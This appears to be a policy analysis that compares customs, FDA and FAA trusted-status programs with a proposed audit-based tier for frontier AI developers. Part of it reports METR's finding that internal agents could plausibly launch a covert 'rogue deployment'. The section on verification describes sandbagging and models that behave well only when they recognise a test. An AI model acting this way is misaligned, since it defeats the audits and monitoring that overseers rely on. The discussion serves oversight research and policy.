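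### Staff and money

CTPAT had 157 staff in July 2025 and an annual budget of $40.5 million, unchanged since fiscal year 2020. It had almost 11,000 members, which works out to about 70 members per employee and a budget of about $3,700 per member.

| Year | Staff | Budget | Members | Members per employee | Budget per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 40 | $18 million | 7,312 | 183 | $2,500 |
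| 2007 | 156 | $55 million | 7,948 | 51 | $6,900 |
| 2016 | 146 | $36 million | 11,490 | 79 | $3,100 |
| 2025 | 157 | $40.5 million | Almost 11,000 | 70 | $3,700 |

The comparison is rough because the staff figures up to 2016 count only security specialists (including supervisors in 2016), while the 2025 figure counts everyone in the program. The 2007 membership figure also counts every company certified since the program began. Still, the budget per member has fallen by nearly half since 2007, even before adjusting for inflation.

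If CBP revalidates each member every four years, the longest interval the law allows, it has to complete about 2,750 validations a year, or 18 per employee. In 2007 it assumed a specialist could complete 20 a year, but employees also have to handle annual self-assessments, new applicants and incidents. Over four years, the program spends about $15,000 per member on all of this, including foreign travel. That is enough for a visit and a document review, but probably not for much testing.

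A vetted-developer tier could spend more on each member. CAISI's $15 million budget, which Sexton considers far too small, would come to $2.5 million for each of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment. That is almost 700 times what CTPAT spends per member, although CAISI has other work and testing a frontier model costs far more than inspecting a warehouse.

### How the EU checks applicants

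The EU avoids the worst fault of early CTPAT by auditing companies before granting them AEO status, instead of just reading their self-assessment questionnaires. Customs then monitors the companies and periodically reassesses them.

This seems to work reasonably well at the admission stage. In its reply to the 2023 audit, the European Commission noted that the auditors had found sound systems for granting AEO status in the five countries they visited. Ireland did well overall despite some flaws, according to The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023).

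The weaknesses were mainly in what happened after admission and in how much practice varied between countries. The European Court of Auditors also thought the Commission did too little to verify compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied*. Member states didn't have to send the Commission information for evaluating the program, and the number that did varied between 9 and 26. The Commission said it intended to address the problem of voluntary reporting.

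Uneven monitoring matters more in the EU than it would among CBP's field offices. Because member states recognise one another's authorisations, a company that is not properly reassessed in its home country keeps its benefits across the union. The Commission also has less control over national customs authorities than CBP headquarters has over its staff. CBP could standardise its record-keeping with a worksheet and a new procedure, but the EU needed a new customs code to require an in-depth check every three years.

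### What the failures had in common

CBP often had the right procedures, but companies still received benefits when it didn't complete them. It meant to validate every member within three years, but certified companies kept their Tier 1 treatment while they waited for a visit. Others could move up to Tier 2 or 3 before making the changes CBP had told them were required. When CBP didn't carry out the annual review of its criteria that the law required, companies could keep qualifying under the old ones.

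CBP also had reasons to tolerate the gaps, since it was short of staff and wanted companies to see it as a partner. Poor records made the gaps harder for managers to notice, so it often took outside auditors to expose them. Almost nine years passed between the 2008 and 2017 audits, and almost nine more before the 2026 audit.

A regulator could instead make the benefits of trusted status end on a set date unless an inspector had recorded a completed check and confirmed that the company had made every required change. This would be unfair to a company whose inspector was late, and the regulator might feel pressure to rush the check. But it would give members a strong reason to support a bigger inspection budget.

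## Auditing an AI developer before granting status

Before a regulator granted an AI developer trusted status, an auditor would have to find out whether thieves could steal its model weights, whether its managers would stop unsafe work, whether it follows its own safety framework, and whether its models are safe. The auditor would learn much less by walking through the developer's offices than a CTPAT specialist can learn about a warehouse by walking through it for a few hours and looking at the locks. Auditors in other industries have usable methods for answering the first three questions, but nobody can yet give a firm answer to the fourth.

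*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Its central requirement is that auditors see confidential information, because a developer's public documents leave out much of what matters. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes these audits.

### What an auditor would have to check

The security of a model's weights is the part of the audit most like a customs check. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An auditor can list who has access to the weights, read the logs and hire testers to try to break in. If the testers fail, other attackers might still succeed. The auditor needs to see the training systems and internal code as well as the public service, because a company may guard one well and neglect the others. Brundage and colleagues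 note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

Internal governance covers who can halt a training run or a release, and whether they ever do. Auditors can find evidence in release checklists, records of decisions, incident reports and interviews with staff. Interviews matter because a company can write a good procedure and ignore it. An auditor with this access can be fairly confident about past decisions, but will find it harder to predict what executives will do when a competitor is about to launch a better model.

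An auditor checks whether a company follows its safety framework by comparing the promises in it with the company's records. If the company promised to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, the auditor can look up the test, repeat part of it and see whether the company waited for the result. These checks can give a firm answer when the promise is precise. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes don't make clear who decides and lack numerical thresholds, which leaves an auditor with no set limit to check a model against.

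To judge the models, auditors need access to the models themselves, including versions without safeguards, which show how much harm the models could do if the safeguards failed. Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because a more skilled tester might find an ability the auditors missed.

A good result in one area can also give a false impression of the whole company. An auditor might approve the flagship product and never see an internal model with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, software can combine many harmless-looking answers to carry out a harmful task. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware. Records of hardware use can reveal a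 training run that the company didn't disclose.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, the company's statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
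| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, about $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems, decision and computing records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampered monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware |
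| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade checks, unknown flaws in cryptography |

Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume that the company isn't lying to them. At AAL-1 they take most of its statements at face value. At AAL-2 they repeat some of the company's own tests, compare its policies with what staff do, and confirm that the models they examined are the ones customers use. AAL-4 is for situations where nobody can assume good faith, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

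The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January, it estimated that AAL-1 was immediately feasible and that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026. It also estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

For a vetted-developer tier, AAL-1 is closer to CTPAT's certification than to its validation, because it relies heavily on what the company says about itself. A regulator could reasonably accept it for small benefits, such as less paperwork. Shorter testing or legal protection should require at least AAL-2.

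The fees wouldn't deter a leading developer. Seven AAL-1 audits, one for each release, would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million a year. Time is a bigger problem. The median gap between releases is 49 days, so a three-month audit would probably end after the developer had replaced the model that was newest when the audit began.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that can change daily. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they are no longer met.

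### What auditors have examined so far

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. These evaluators tested models at a single moment and seldom looked at how companies managed risk. In one of the few exceptions, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside reviewers also examined the safety work behind gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems as well, which brought in expertise but was hardly independent.

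METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited step-by-step reasoning, and to private information such as how staff used the models.

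In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of them would run without people's knowledge. METR also stated that the companies had not made it remove anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. The pilot therefore shows that rival developers will open their unreleased models to the same outsider, and that the outsider can publish an unwelcome result.

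METR's pilot would still be a poor basis for granting trusted status. It looked at one kind of risk for one month, and it didn't audit whether each company followed its framework or could protect its weights. METR also didn't set a pass mark, so a regulator would have to decide whether "plausibly" is acceptable and, if it isn't, what a company would have to change.

Assessors' lack of independence is another weakness. METR discloses that the companies it assesses have given it access to their models and free use of them. An OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of credits when METR investigated. METR spent them on a model from the same family as the one under investigation, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An assessor that offends a developer may lose the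 access it needs for its next study, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

Other sources of money could help. Fortune (2026) reported that insurers might require audits before covering AI developers or the businesses that rely on them, and that investors might demand them too. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has good reason to want a strict auditor. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from an AI insurance company and from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder.

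### Why models are harder to verify than warehouses

A general-purpose model is harder to inspect fully than a warehouse, where an inspector can try every door. The model can receive practically any request, so even a large set of tests covers a tiny share of possible requests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that researchers still struggle to build tests that measure what they are supposed to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

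Statistics put a limit on what clean tests can prove. If a model fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

*p ≈ 3 / n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If people used the model ten million times a day, that rate would still allow up to 10,000 failures daily. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but criminals search for requests that work rather than picking them at random. Testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch, yet officials received a report of a way around them within three days of the launch.

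Developers keep adjusting their models, the instructions that guide them, the filters that screen requests and the tools the models can use after an audit, whereas a warehouse stays much the same after an inspection. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

The third difficulty is that a model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. It might deliberately perform poorly to hide an ability, which evaluators call "sandbagging", or follow rules that it breaks in ordinary use. A warehouse inspector can arrive unannounced so that the owner has less chance to tidy up, but a surprise test of a model doesn't help if the model can recognise the test from its content.

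Suppose a model has a harmful tendency that would show up in 2 percent of test scenarios if it behaved naturally. An auditor who runs 200 scenarios would then have a 98 percent chance of seeing the tendency at least once. If the model recognises 95 percent of the scenarios as tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Auditors can respond by making tests more realistic, reading the model's reasoning and studying its internal workings, but these methods require much deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

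METR's finding about internal agents suggests that the concern is no longer only theoretical. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report cases where a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test meant to provoke it.

### Audits against rules that developers wrote

Compliance audits avoid many of these difficulties because they check only whether a company kept its promises. Critics reply that keeping promises proves little when the company chose them itself. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that developers "kind of write their own rules". The *Second key update* (2025), work by an international group of experts republished by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but that some have put them into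 practice better than others.

Trusted status could encourage developers to make their safety frameworks even vaguer if they had to pass an audit to get faster treatment. A developer that promises ten difficult tests could fail the audit by skipping any one of them. It could reduce that risk by promising only to "consider appropriate testing," which is almost impossible to violate.

Ball replies that developers currently know the most about good practice. Officials who wrote detailed rules now would have less experience with frontier models than the developers they were regulating, and the rules might soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach on similar grounds. Governments may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Letting developers design their practices, disclose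 the evidence and submit to checks produces information that lawmakers can use later. Ball advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in keeping control of its own rules.

A company can know more than anyone else about a danger and still have a commercial reason to play it down. Boeing understood the 737 MAX better than its regulator did, and Brundage and colleagues cite the aircraft's crashes as a warning against letting companies certify themselves.

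The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ball gives a good reason to let developers draft the practices, but the critics give a good reason for someone else to decide whether those practices are sufficient. An outside assessor can judge that without knowing more than every developer. An assessor that has seen several companies' methods can ask one company why it skips a test that its competitors run.

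### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check for the largest developers and only the less strict one for other developers it covers.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers, by three-year totals | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
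| Assessor | A competent outside auditor | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially followed its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |

The bill defines risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This at least gives assessors a standard that the developer didn't write. Taken literally, though, the standard is very permissive toward useful models. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass with a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $50 billion. An IVO would also have to estimate the benefits and the risk, neither of which is easy.

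Compliance auditors and IVOs would both get timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer could make compliance auditors read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. It could impose only narrow security rules on an IVO, and the IVO would have to report anything that limited its work. A developer that denied an IVO the required access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

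The developer could pay its compliance auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. These rules would stop a company from buying a favorable report outright, but the auditor would still want to be rehired the next year. Accounting has had the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients, and auditors of frontier AI would also have only a few large clients.

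To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan to the Commerce Department covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for correcting faults. Officials would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the IVO independent of the AI industry. They would write more detailed rules on conflicts of interest and disclosing sources of funding. An IVO could use specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for their work.

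The Commerce Department would have to revoke the license of an IVO that misled officials, departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give IVOs a strong reason to put their concerns in writing, and possibly to report so many minor ones that officials miss a serious one.

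The license matters more because the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might be willing to assess a frontier model. But accounting firms risk more from a bad audit than IVOs would. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

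The IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress an unfavorable draft. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was enough. Officials could order additional assessments, and new risks would trigger extra reports. But the bill doesn't specify when a developer must make the changes, leaving that to later regulations. Status in a vetted-developer tier could be withheld until the IVO confirmed the changes.

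### State rules for auditors

Several states acted before Congress did. Illinois's new law requires frontier developers to have independent audits every year, and Virginia has told a state commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition.

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that the governor's office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One law sets criteria for designating IVOs. The state agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on their selection and regulation, according to CalMatters. The other law creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported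 both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because it thought a separate California system would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Xinhua describes a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of the definition also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 53 requires large developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves, so a registered auditor could confirm that a company obeys the law without judging whether its safeguards are good enough.

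On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a more ambitious bill, the Assure Act. It would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that state officials could also halt the training of a model in an emergency. Auditors who work inside a company can notice changes that a yearly visit would miss. They may also become friendly with the people they check, so a regulator would do well to rotate them.

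### The FDA's attempt to appraise companies instead of products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already tried something similar to a vetted-developer tier. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot for software that acts as a medical device. Developers update such software often, and the FDA thought its rules, whose basic structure dates from 1976, were too slow for it. Under Pre-Cert, the agency would appraise a company's culture and working methods. If it judged the company excellent, it would give the company's products a shorter review before sale and monitor their performance afterwards.

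Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson and Roche, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *FDA’s Special Treatment Of Big Tech Faces Mounting Scrutiny*, which also reports complaints about secrecy. Several Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Patty Murray, asked the FDA whether faster approvals would turn Americans into guinea pigs.

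FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains how the agency tested the idea. Staff first revisited products they had already reviewed and considered whether a summary of the company's appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. They also planned to compare normal applications for new products with mock ones that combined an appraisal with a shorter review. Real products still went through the full process, so the experiment couldn't put an unsafe device on the market.

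The appraisals produced useful information. FDA staff met engineers, security specialists, clinicians and customer service teams, and collected 250 performance measures, such as complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw an update. They learned more from figures like these than from written procedures. They also went into much more depth during in-person visits than in remote meetings, though the remote meetings were still valuable.

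The agency deliberately began without fixed criteria because it didn't want to narrow the design too soon. As a result, the appraisals weren't specific enough to support a decision about a product. The companies also supplied different kinds of information, which staff struggled to turn into a repeatable method. Medium-length summaries were the least useful to reviewers because they raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had qualified or a report detailed enough to examine properly.

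The law also limited the pilot. An agency needs permission from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more parties, so the pilot had only nine companies. The FDA had to use a route called De Novo, which is meant for new types of device, and it found few suitable products. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would have applied to every later device of that type, including those from companies that nobody had appraised. The FDA also couldn't demand information beyond what the law already required.

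The FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach wasn't practical without new legislation. Al-Faruque (2022) recounts in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who had warned about this for years, blamed the agency for wasting time and the industry for encouraging it. Al-Faruque also points out that new companies would have been at a disadvantage because established ones have more data to show an appraiser.

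New powers wouldn't have solved every problem, because the FDA also found that appraising a company couldn't replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. These reviews were especially valuable for new and higher-risk devices. The FDA also hadn't worked out how to identify low-risk devices that needed only a company appraisal. Frontier models are new and potentially high-risk, and they have a far wider range of uses than a medical app. The FDA's experience is therefore strong evidence against letting trusted developers skip safety tests on their most capable models.

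The agency did see a narrower use for appraisals. Some of the documents that companies file with each product describe how they write, test and maintain all their software. Officials could assess that material once and rely on it for several products. This supports the idea of a single yearly file on an AI developer's security and governance.

Thompson preferred another way to speed up updates, one the FDA had already used for some products. A company describes in advance how its software may change and which tests each change must pass, and can then release updates that stay within the plan. A regulator could offer trusted AI developers a similar arrangement for routine updates, and require a new review whenever a model's dangerous abilities exceeded what the plan allowed.

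## Following up incidents and withdrawing status

A developer can pass a thorough audit and lose its model weights to thieves a month later. Officials then have to find out what went wrong and decide whether the company should keep its status. CBP has faced similar decisions many times, but according to GAO's January 2026 audit, it rarely carried out the full investigation its own guidance required, and sometimes gave no reason for skipping it.

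### What CBP should do after an incident

Each day, staff at CTPAT headquarters check the previous 24 hours of entries in SEACATS, CBP's database of seized property, for incidents that involve members. They enter these in a spreadsheet, the incident log, and tell their supervisors. A specialist then reviews the incident and may ask the company for documents or visit its site. CBP's guidance requires a "post-incident analysis" of each incident to establish whether the member was to blame and whether CBP should suspend or remove it.

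In fiscal years 2020 through 2024, CBP linked 480 members to about 2,200 incidents. Its staff carried out 35 post-incident analyses, enough to cover less than 2 percent of the incidents. Officials told GAO that staff do an analysis only when the program's leaders ask for one after getting more information from the company. They also said the written guidance was outdated. They began discussing an update in April 2025 but gave GAO no completion date.

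Workload only partly explains the gap. The program averaged 440 incidents a year, or about three for each of its 157 employees. In fiscal year 2024 the log grew by roughly 1,000 incidents, or more than six per employee, and some were small trademark violations that hardly deserve a full investigation. CBP had good reason to be selective, but it had no written rule for separating serious incidents from minor ones, so nobody can tell whether the 35 it investigated were the right ones to choose.

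### How many members lost their status

CBP can suspend or remove a member whose security falls short, but the law doesn't require it to. Officials said they try to fix the problem with the company first, and consider all the circumstances before deciding each case. CBP's records list 166 suspensions and removals, which would be 35 percent of the 480 members involved in incidents.

The true share may be lower, because 30 of the 166 records look like duplicates, with the same incident date, type and location. CBP officials confirmed that the one example GAO showed them was a duplicate. CBP acted against at most 136 members (28 percent) if all 30 are surplus copies, or at most 151 (31 percent) if they are 15 pairs. GAO considered the records too unreliable to determine how CBP had treated these members.

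Even an accurate percentage wouldn't show whether CBP was too lenient. Two-thirds of the 480 members were involved in only one incident, and some were probably blameless, such as a carrier whose customer hid drugs in a parcel. It would be more useful to know whether CBP acted against the members with the worst records. In at least one case, CBP took more than two years to act.

### The air carrier

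In September 2021, CBP linked an air carrier in the program to a seizure of prescription medication. The carrier's file records that CBP would not conduct an incident analysis but includes no explanation. CBP also did not change the carrier's status.

| Period | Status | Further incidents | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to October 2023 | Member | 37 | About 1.5 |
| October 2023 to April 2024 | Suspended | 3 | About 0.5 |
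| April to September 2024 | Reinstated | 76 | 13 to 15 |

One of the 76 incidents happened on the day CBP reinstated the carrier. The available records show no further action against the carrier before the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2024.

The table shows more incidents after the carrier got its status back, but around that time CBP also began recording seizures of fentanyl precursor chemicals and small trademark violations. Recorded incidents involving members rose fourfold between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and those involving air carriers rose from 99 to 428. The carrier's monthly average rose about ninefold after its return, but if the new counting began partway through the year, it could account for much of that increase too. A large airline also carries freight for many customers, and the audit doesn't give the carrier's volume.

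None of this excuses the missing explanation in 2021 or the two years that followed. CBP may have had a good reason to keep the carrier in the program, but its managers couldn't check the reason because nobody had written it down.

GAO found the case in a random sample of five members involved in incidents. Across the sample, staff had declined to investigate eight incidents without saying why. The sample is too small to show how common such cases were, but the carrier's history is unlikely to be a rare exception. If only 1 percent of the members involved in incidents had a similar history, a random sample of five would include one about 5 percent of the time.

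### Why CBP lost track

CBP staff fill in the incident log by hand. About 39 percent of its records (1,493) don't describe the goods that officers seized. Newark has both an airport and a seaport, but only nine records specify which one the incident involved. Another 323 leave this out, misspell the name or give the wrong state. An analyst who suspected a smuggling route through Newark's docks would have had to look up the cases one at a time.

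The log can also overstate the number of incidents because staff make a separate entry for each member involved. They should enter the quantity of seized goods only once, so if two members are involved in a seizure of 500 grams of marijuana, one entry should show 500 and the other zero. GAO found entries that repeated the full amount for several members. Officials said staff may list everyone connected with a seizure before they know who was responsible, so an innocent company can appear in the log beside a guilty one.

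The log leaves out incidents that members report themselves or that specialists in field offices discover. Staff describe these in the Portal as narrative text, which the program doesn't systematically collect or analyse. CBP called its approach "top-down", with headquarters finding incidents and passing them to the field. The program's acting director thought self-reports were infrequent, but officials had no figures and no easy way to count them. A company that admits a problem before anyone catches it gives CBP useful evidence about its honesty.

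Of the 166 enforcement records, 99 had at least one blank field, and 59 of those were missing both the type of incident and its location. The Portal couldn't export the records for analysis, so CBP staff had to extract them from the underlying system. With records like these, a specialist could easily treat a member's twentieth incident as the first. GAO doesn't claim that this happened with the air carrier, but it concluded that CBP couldn't properly determine why repeat offenders had stayed in the program.

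GAO recommended that CBP adopt written, risk-based criteria for choosing how to investigate an incident and when to suspend a member, and that it document each decision, including decisions to do nothing. GAO also suggested automatic checks on the records staff enter. These fixes require few resources, and an AI regulator could adopt them from the first day.

### When an AEO loses its status

Before suspending a company, EU customs authorities normally discuss the problem with it and agree on a remedy and a deadline. They can check its shipments more often in the meantime. A company can also request its own suspension if it needs time to meet a criterion. The European Court of Auditors found that the five countries it visited generally handled suspension and revocation (the EU's term for removal) well, and that they made sure companies received no benefits while suspended or after losing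 their status.

The countries had more trouble deciding which violations were bad enough to lead to a company losing its status. EU rules exclude traders that have committed serious or repeated infringements of customs or tax law, but they don't define "serious" or "repeated".

| Country | Serious infringement | Repeated infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | A fine above 25,000 leva (about €12,800) for a customs offence or 15,000 leva (about €7,700) for a tax offence | A similar offence within a year |
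| Netherlands | A crime punishable by at least four years in prison | No clear definition |
| Denmark, Ireland, Spain | No clear definition | No clear definition |

Under a fixed rule, companies know what to expect, but the rule can miss obvious patterns. Bulgaria doesn't count offences in different areas as repeated, so a company could break a series of unrelated rules without being treated as a repeat offender. A lot of careless behavior would fall below the Dutch threshold for a serious infringement. Officials who judge case by case can consider all of this, but they might treat two companies with the same record differently.

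The missing definition hasn't necessarily led to many bad decisions. The Irish Times reported that Ireland did well in the audit without one. But some customs authorities told the auditors that the limited guidance had let in traders that had probably committed such infringements. The European Commission agreed to clarify the concept, mainly in its guidance, with a target date of 2025. It made no commitment about future legislation.

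An AEO may have branches in other member states. Customs authorities there must immediately tell the authority that granted the status about anything that could affect that status. In the countries the auditors visited, they didn't report the branches' infringements, so the granting authority had no reason to reassess the company. The same could happen with an AI developer if one agency handled its trusted status and another received reports about its models.

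The EU can't say exactly how often companies lose AEO status. Member states must record every reassessment, suspension and revocation in a shared system, but they often don't. A change in the law required them to reassess 14,707 authorisations by May 2019, but the system shows only 13,003 reassessments. The Commission couldn't give the auditors accurate figures for suspensions and revocations. Since 2021, it has checked the data's quality and told member states what to correct.

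Under the reform of the customs code, customs should suspend the new "Trust and Check" status of a trader involved in fraud or a serious infringement of the other laws that customs applies, according to the summary in Parltrack's *Establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority*. The word "should" makes this firmer than CTPAT's discretionary approach, but officials would still need to agree on what "serious" means.

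### Boeing's certification powers

A customs authority can remove one importer from a program of thousands without much effect on trade. Frontier AI developers, like Boeing, are harder to replace.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some companies to do part of its certification work. An independent group inside Boeing represents the agency. One of the group's tasks was to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a newly built plane is safe to operate. The FAA took this task back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. But the agency left Boeing's wider authorisation in place and in May 2025 renewed it for three years, according to the FAA (2025).

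The FAA could withdraw this task without closing Boeing's factories because FAA inspectors could issue the certificates instead. It returned the task in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some planes in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that production quality findings over eight months were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. Boeing regained the task for all 737 MAX and 787 planes on 20 July 2026, about seven years after losing it for the MAX.

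Alternating weeks are a clever way to test whether a company deserves to regain a power, because officials can compare its work with their own. The result is still limited, because Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the agency was watching. Comparable findings also suggest only that both groups were about equally good at spotting faults, and the FAA's announcement doesn't say how many they found.

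The FAA's tougher approach also didn't prevent the next serious incident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight and forced an emergency landing, according to The Jakarta Post's *US permits Boeing to resume certifications on some planes* (2025). The plane was nearly new, and the FAA had been issuing the MAX's certificates itself since 2019. A check at the end of production can miss a mistake made earlier. The FAA now says that letting Boeing issue certificates again gives FAA inspectors more time for those earlier stages. That is a sensible use of inspectors, but the agency had good reason to be cautious, since congressional investigators had criticised it for being too close to Boeing.

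An AI regulator could copy the partial withdrawal more easily than the alternating weeks. Boeing finishes dozens of planes a month, but a developer that releases a model every 49 days would release only about five in eight months. Officials would learn more by running hundreds of individual safety tests themselves and comparing their results with the developer's.

### Losing status without doing anything wrong

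The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the Fable 5 directive, also runs a trusted status called Validated End-User. It lets a vetted foreign plant receive certain American technology without a separate export license for each shipment. In August 2025 the bureau announced that the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix would lose the status for their plants in China at the end of the year. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also lost it for its plant in Nanjing.

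The bureau described the status as a loophole that put American chipmakers at a disadvantage, and didn't accuse the companies of misconduct. It planned to grant licenses for what the plants needed to keep operating, but not for expansions or upgrades. The companies had met their obligations but lost the status because the government's policy had changed.

AI developers would have reason to worry that a new administration could abolish faster review after they had spent millions of dollars on audits to earn it. A government can't promise never to change its policy, but it can promise several months' notice and let companies finish any review already under way. It should also announce publicly that the withdrawal isn't a punishment, because customers may otherwise assume that the developer failed a safety check.

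### Incident reports from AI developers

Customs officers can discover smuggled goods by opening a container. An AI regulator will often depend on the developer to report that something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would set the following deadlines:

| What has happened | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred | The developer reports to the Commerce Department | 72 hours |
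| The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer tells law enforcement | 24 hours |
| An earlier finding of acceptable risk, a recommended fix or a statement by the developer no longer holds | The IVO sends a supplemental report to officials and the developer | 7 days |
| The developer receives a supplemental report | It sends the IVO its plan for a remedy | 7 days |
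| The IVO receives the plan | It gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate | 7 days |

The developer must send officials its response and the IVO's opinion within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. Officials would therefore hear about a problem within a week of the IVO identifying it, but might wait four weeks to learn whether the remedy was good enough. At the current pace of releases, the developer could be more than halfway to its next model by then.

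The 72 hours begin only when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, and the seven days begin only when the IVO reaches a conclusion. A developer that investigates slowly can delay its report without missing the deadline. CTPAT requires members to start an internal investigation as soon as they learn of an incident, and a vetted-developer tier could add the same rule.

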